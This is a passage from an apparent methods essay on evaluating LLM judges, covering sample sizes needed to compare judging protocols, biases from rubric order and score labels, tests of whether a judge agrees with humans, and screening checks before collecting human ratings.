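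n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.1984]² / 0.04² ≈ 980

Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 3,900 items. Many validation sets are far smaller. If the protocols still disagree in correctness on 20% of items, the smallest difference that each of these sets could detect with 80% power is:

| Size of set | Example | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Conversations per framework in Kumar and colleagues' study | 17 points |
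| 60 | Replies rated by Chi and colleagues' trained raters | 16 points |
| 320 | Responses in the version of MT-Bench that Xu and colleagues used | 7 points |
| 620 | Pairs in JudgeBench | 5 points |

Google Cloud recommended 100 to 1,000 prompts, but a set of 100 could detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Finding no significant difference with so few items does not show that the protocols are equally good.

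Running the judge ten times on 100 replies still gives only 100 items. Responses to the same prompt are also not fully independent. Xu and colleagues' version of SummEval, a dataset of rated news summaries, has 1,600 ratings of 400 summaries, but those summaries are of only 100 articles.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are right. If 20% of them differ from what most competent raters would say, and these errors are unrelated to the protocol, a true gap of 4 points will look like 2.4. Detecting that would take about 2,700 items. Testing six criteria separately, with a stricter threshold of 5%/6 for each, raises the original requirement of 980 items to about 1,500.

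The evaluator can measure d before anyone rates a reply. When two protocols give different yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them matches the label, so people need to label only the disagreements, about 196 of 980 replies, to establish which protocol is more accurate. The evaluator would still need ratings of a random sample of all the replies to estimate overall accuracy and agreement among people.

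On a scale from 1 to 5, comparing the size of the errors makes more sense. If the difference between the two protocols' absolute errors has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across replies, detecting an average difference of 0.1 points takes about 500 replies. For correlations, Xu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They repeatedly sampled the items with replacement and recalculated the difference between two conditions on each sample. The same method works for kappa. When several replies answer the same message, the evaluator should sample them together as a group.

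### Rubric order, labels and combined criteria

An evaluator can easily change more than the protocol by accident. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the order of the score levels and the labels for the scores while keeping the responses fixed. The judges' scores for 2,780 responses in a dataset called BiGGen Bench had these Spearman correlations with human scores:

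| Judge | Numbers, 1 to 5 | Numbers, 5 to 1 | Numbers, random order | Letters, E to A | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.510 |

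Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 helped all five judges here, but on a second dataset with human scores it helped three and hurt two. The largest changes in the table are about 0.03, not much smaller than the average difference of 0.05 that Chiang and Lee found between score-first and reason-first. If a researcher changed the protocol and edited the rubric at the same time, they could therefore mistake one effect for the other.

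The judges wrote detailed feedback before every score, so reasoning first doesn't remove these effects. Li and colleagues didn't run a score-only version, which might have shown whether reasoning first reduces them.

A judge's top picks can also change a lot even when correlation changes little. When Xu and colleagues changed only the order of the rubric, the top-ranked response changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. They also used a set of orders in which each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%.

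Using the same rubric for every protocol isn't quite enough, because the rubric's order might suit one protocol better than another. It is safer to vary the order between runs and use the same set of orders for each protocol. Xu and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Among the judges that benefited, using three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and using five gave about 85%.

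The labels should also stay the same. AWS uses phrases such as "Not at all" and "Not generally" and converts them to numbers. These phrases may be easier for a judge to interpret than 0 or 1, but both begin with "Not", so the probability of the first token can't distinguish them. An evaluator who wants the mean of the judgement distribution should choose labels whose first tokens differ.

Scoring several criteria in one call also complicates this comparison, because earlier scores can act like a rationale for later ones. Only a score-only judge's first score is then truly score-only. Separate calls avoid this, but the judge must reread the conversation for each one. If that costs too much, the evaluator should vary the order of the criteria too.

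### Is the judge as good as another human rater?

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-step test for this and applies it to 54 LLM judges. The judges and three human annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers.

The first step rejects any judge whose scores have a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36 judges. The second calculates the judge's kappa with each annotator and takes the average, κ. It then compares this with the kappas between the human annotators:

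z = (κ − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A judge is "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a super-consistent judge could be either more reliable or oversimplifying the task.

Using kappa as well as correlation is sensible, but three annotators form only three pairs, too few to estimate a standard deviation. The test also becomes easier to pass when agreement varies more between pairs. Kumar and colleagues' three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.62, 0.26 and 0.29 on whether a reply communicated understanding. The mean is 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.16, so any judge with a kappa between about 0.23 and 0.55 would count as human-like. If the three human kappas were almost equal, a judge could fail by a trivial margin.

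The published z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's human average of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below that average, but its z-score is positive (+0.61). The z-scores would fit a human average of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.024. Han and colleagues mention that the human average varies with the judge in the group, but agreement among the same people on the same items shouldn't depend on the judge. With an average of 0.801 and the same standard deviation, none of the four judges labeled super-consistent would qualify.

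The first step's cutoff of 0.80 would be too strict for subjective responses. When raters correlate with one another at 0.4, even an ideal judge would correlate at only about 0.82 with the average of three raters, so the cutoff would reject nearly every useful judge.

A better test would use more raters and bootstrap a confidence interval for judge–human agreement minus human–human agreement. Before seeing the results, the evaluator would decide how large a shortfall is acceptable. If that were 0.05, the evaluator would accept the judge only if the whole interval lay above −0.05. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because almost any judge will pass that test if the study is small enough.

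### What to check before asking people

It makes sense to reject bad judges and broken prompts before collecting human ratings, which are expensive. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* and tried it on a model that coaches dental hygiene students. Five LLM judges, three running locally and two hosted by commercial providers, scored the coaching on seven measures.

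DeShong and colleagues first look for missing, constant or off-scale scores. They then check whether each local judge agrees with the hosted judges about as well as those agree with each other, whether any judge favours models from its own family, and whether the choice of coaching model depends on the judge. They found that one coaching model's answers were sometimes cut off, and that one hosted judge reported hallucinations that no other judge reported.

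Two local judges passed the agreement check on six of the seven measures. But the hosted judges are the standard for this check, and they could share the same mistakes. A local judge also passes if its confidence interval includes zero difference, which DeShong and colleagues acknowledge isn't evidence of equivalence. They propose comparing the judges with experts as a final stage but haven't done so.

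The simplest check an evaluator can use to compare protocols is to count the outputs without a usable score. OpenAI's scoring tool turns any non-numeric output into a 0, so a reason-first judge that runs out of tokens before its score would appear to have rated the reply as terrible. The evaluator should also check some score-only outputs for visible reasoning.

The evaluator can then make changes that should have an obvious effect on the judge's verdict. Deleting "I'm sorry" from the reply to the bereaved user should not raise its warmth score, and "Cheer up, it was only a dog" should score lower than the original. Swapping two replies or adding an irrelevant label shouldn't change the verdict. If either does, the evaluator could try a stricter protocol such as Proof-Before-Preference, as long as it still ranks better replies above worse ones.

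A protocol that fails these checks probably isn't worth testing against human ratings. The ratings are still needed after a protocol passes, because it might score warmth in a way no bereaved person would recognise, and only human ratings can reveal that.
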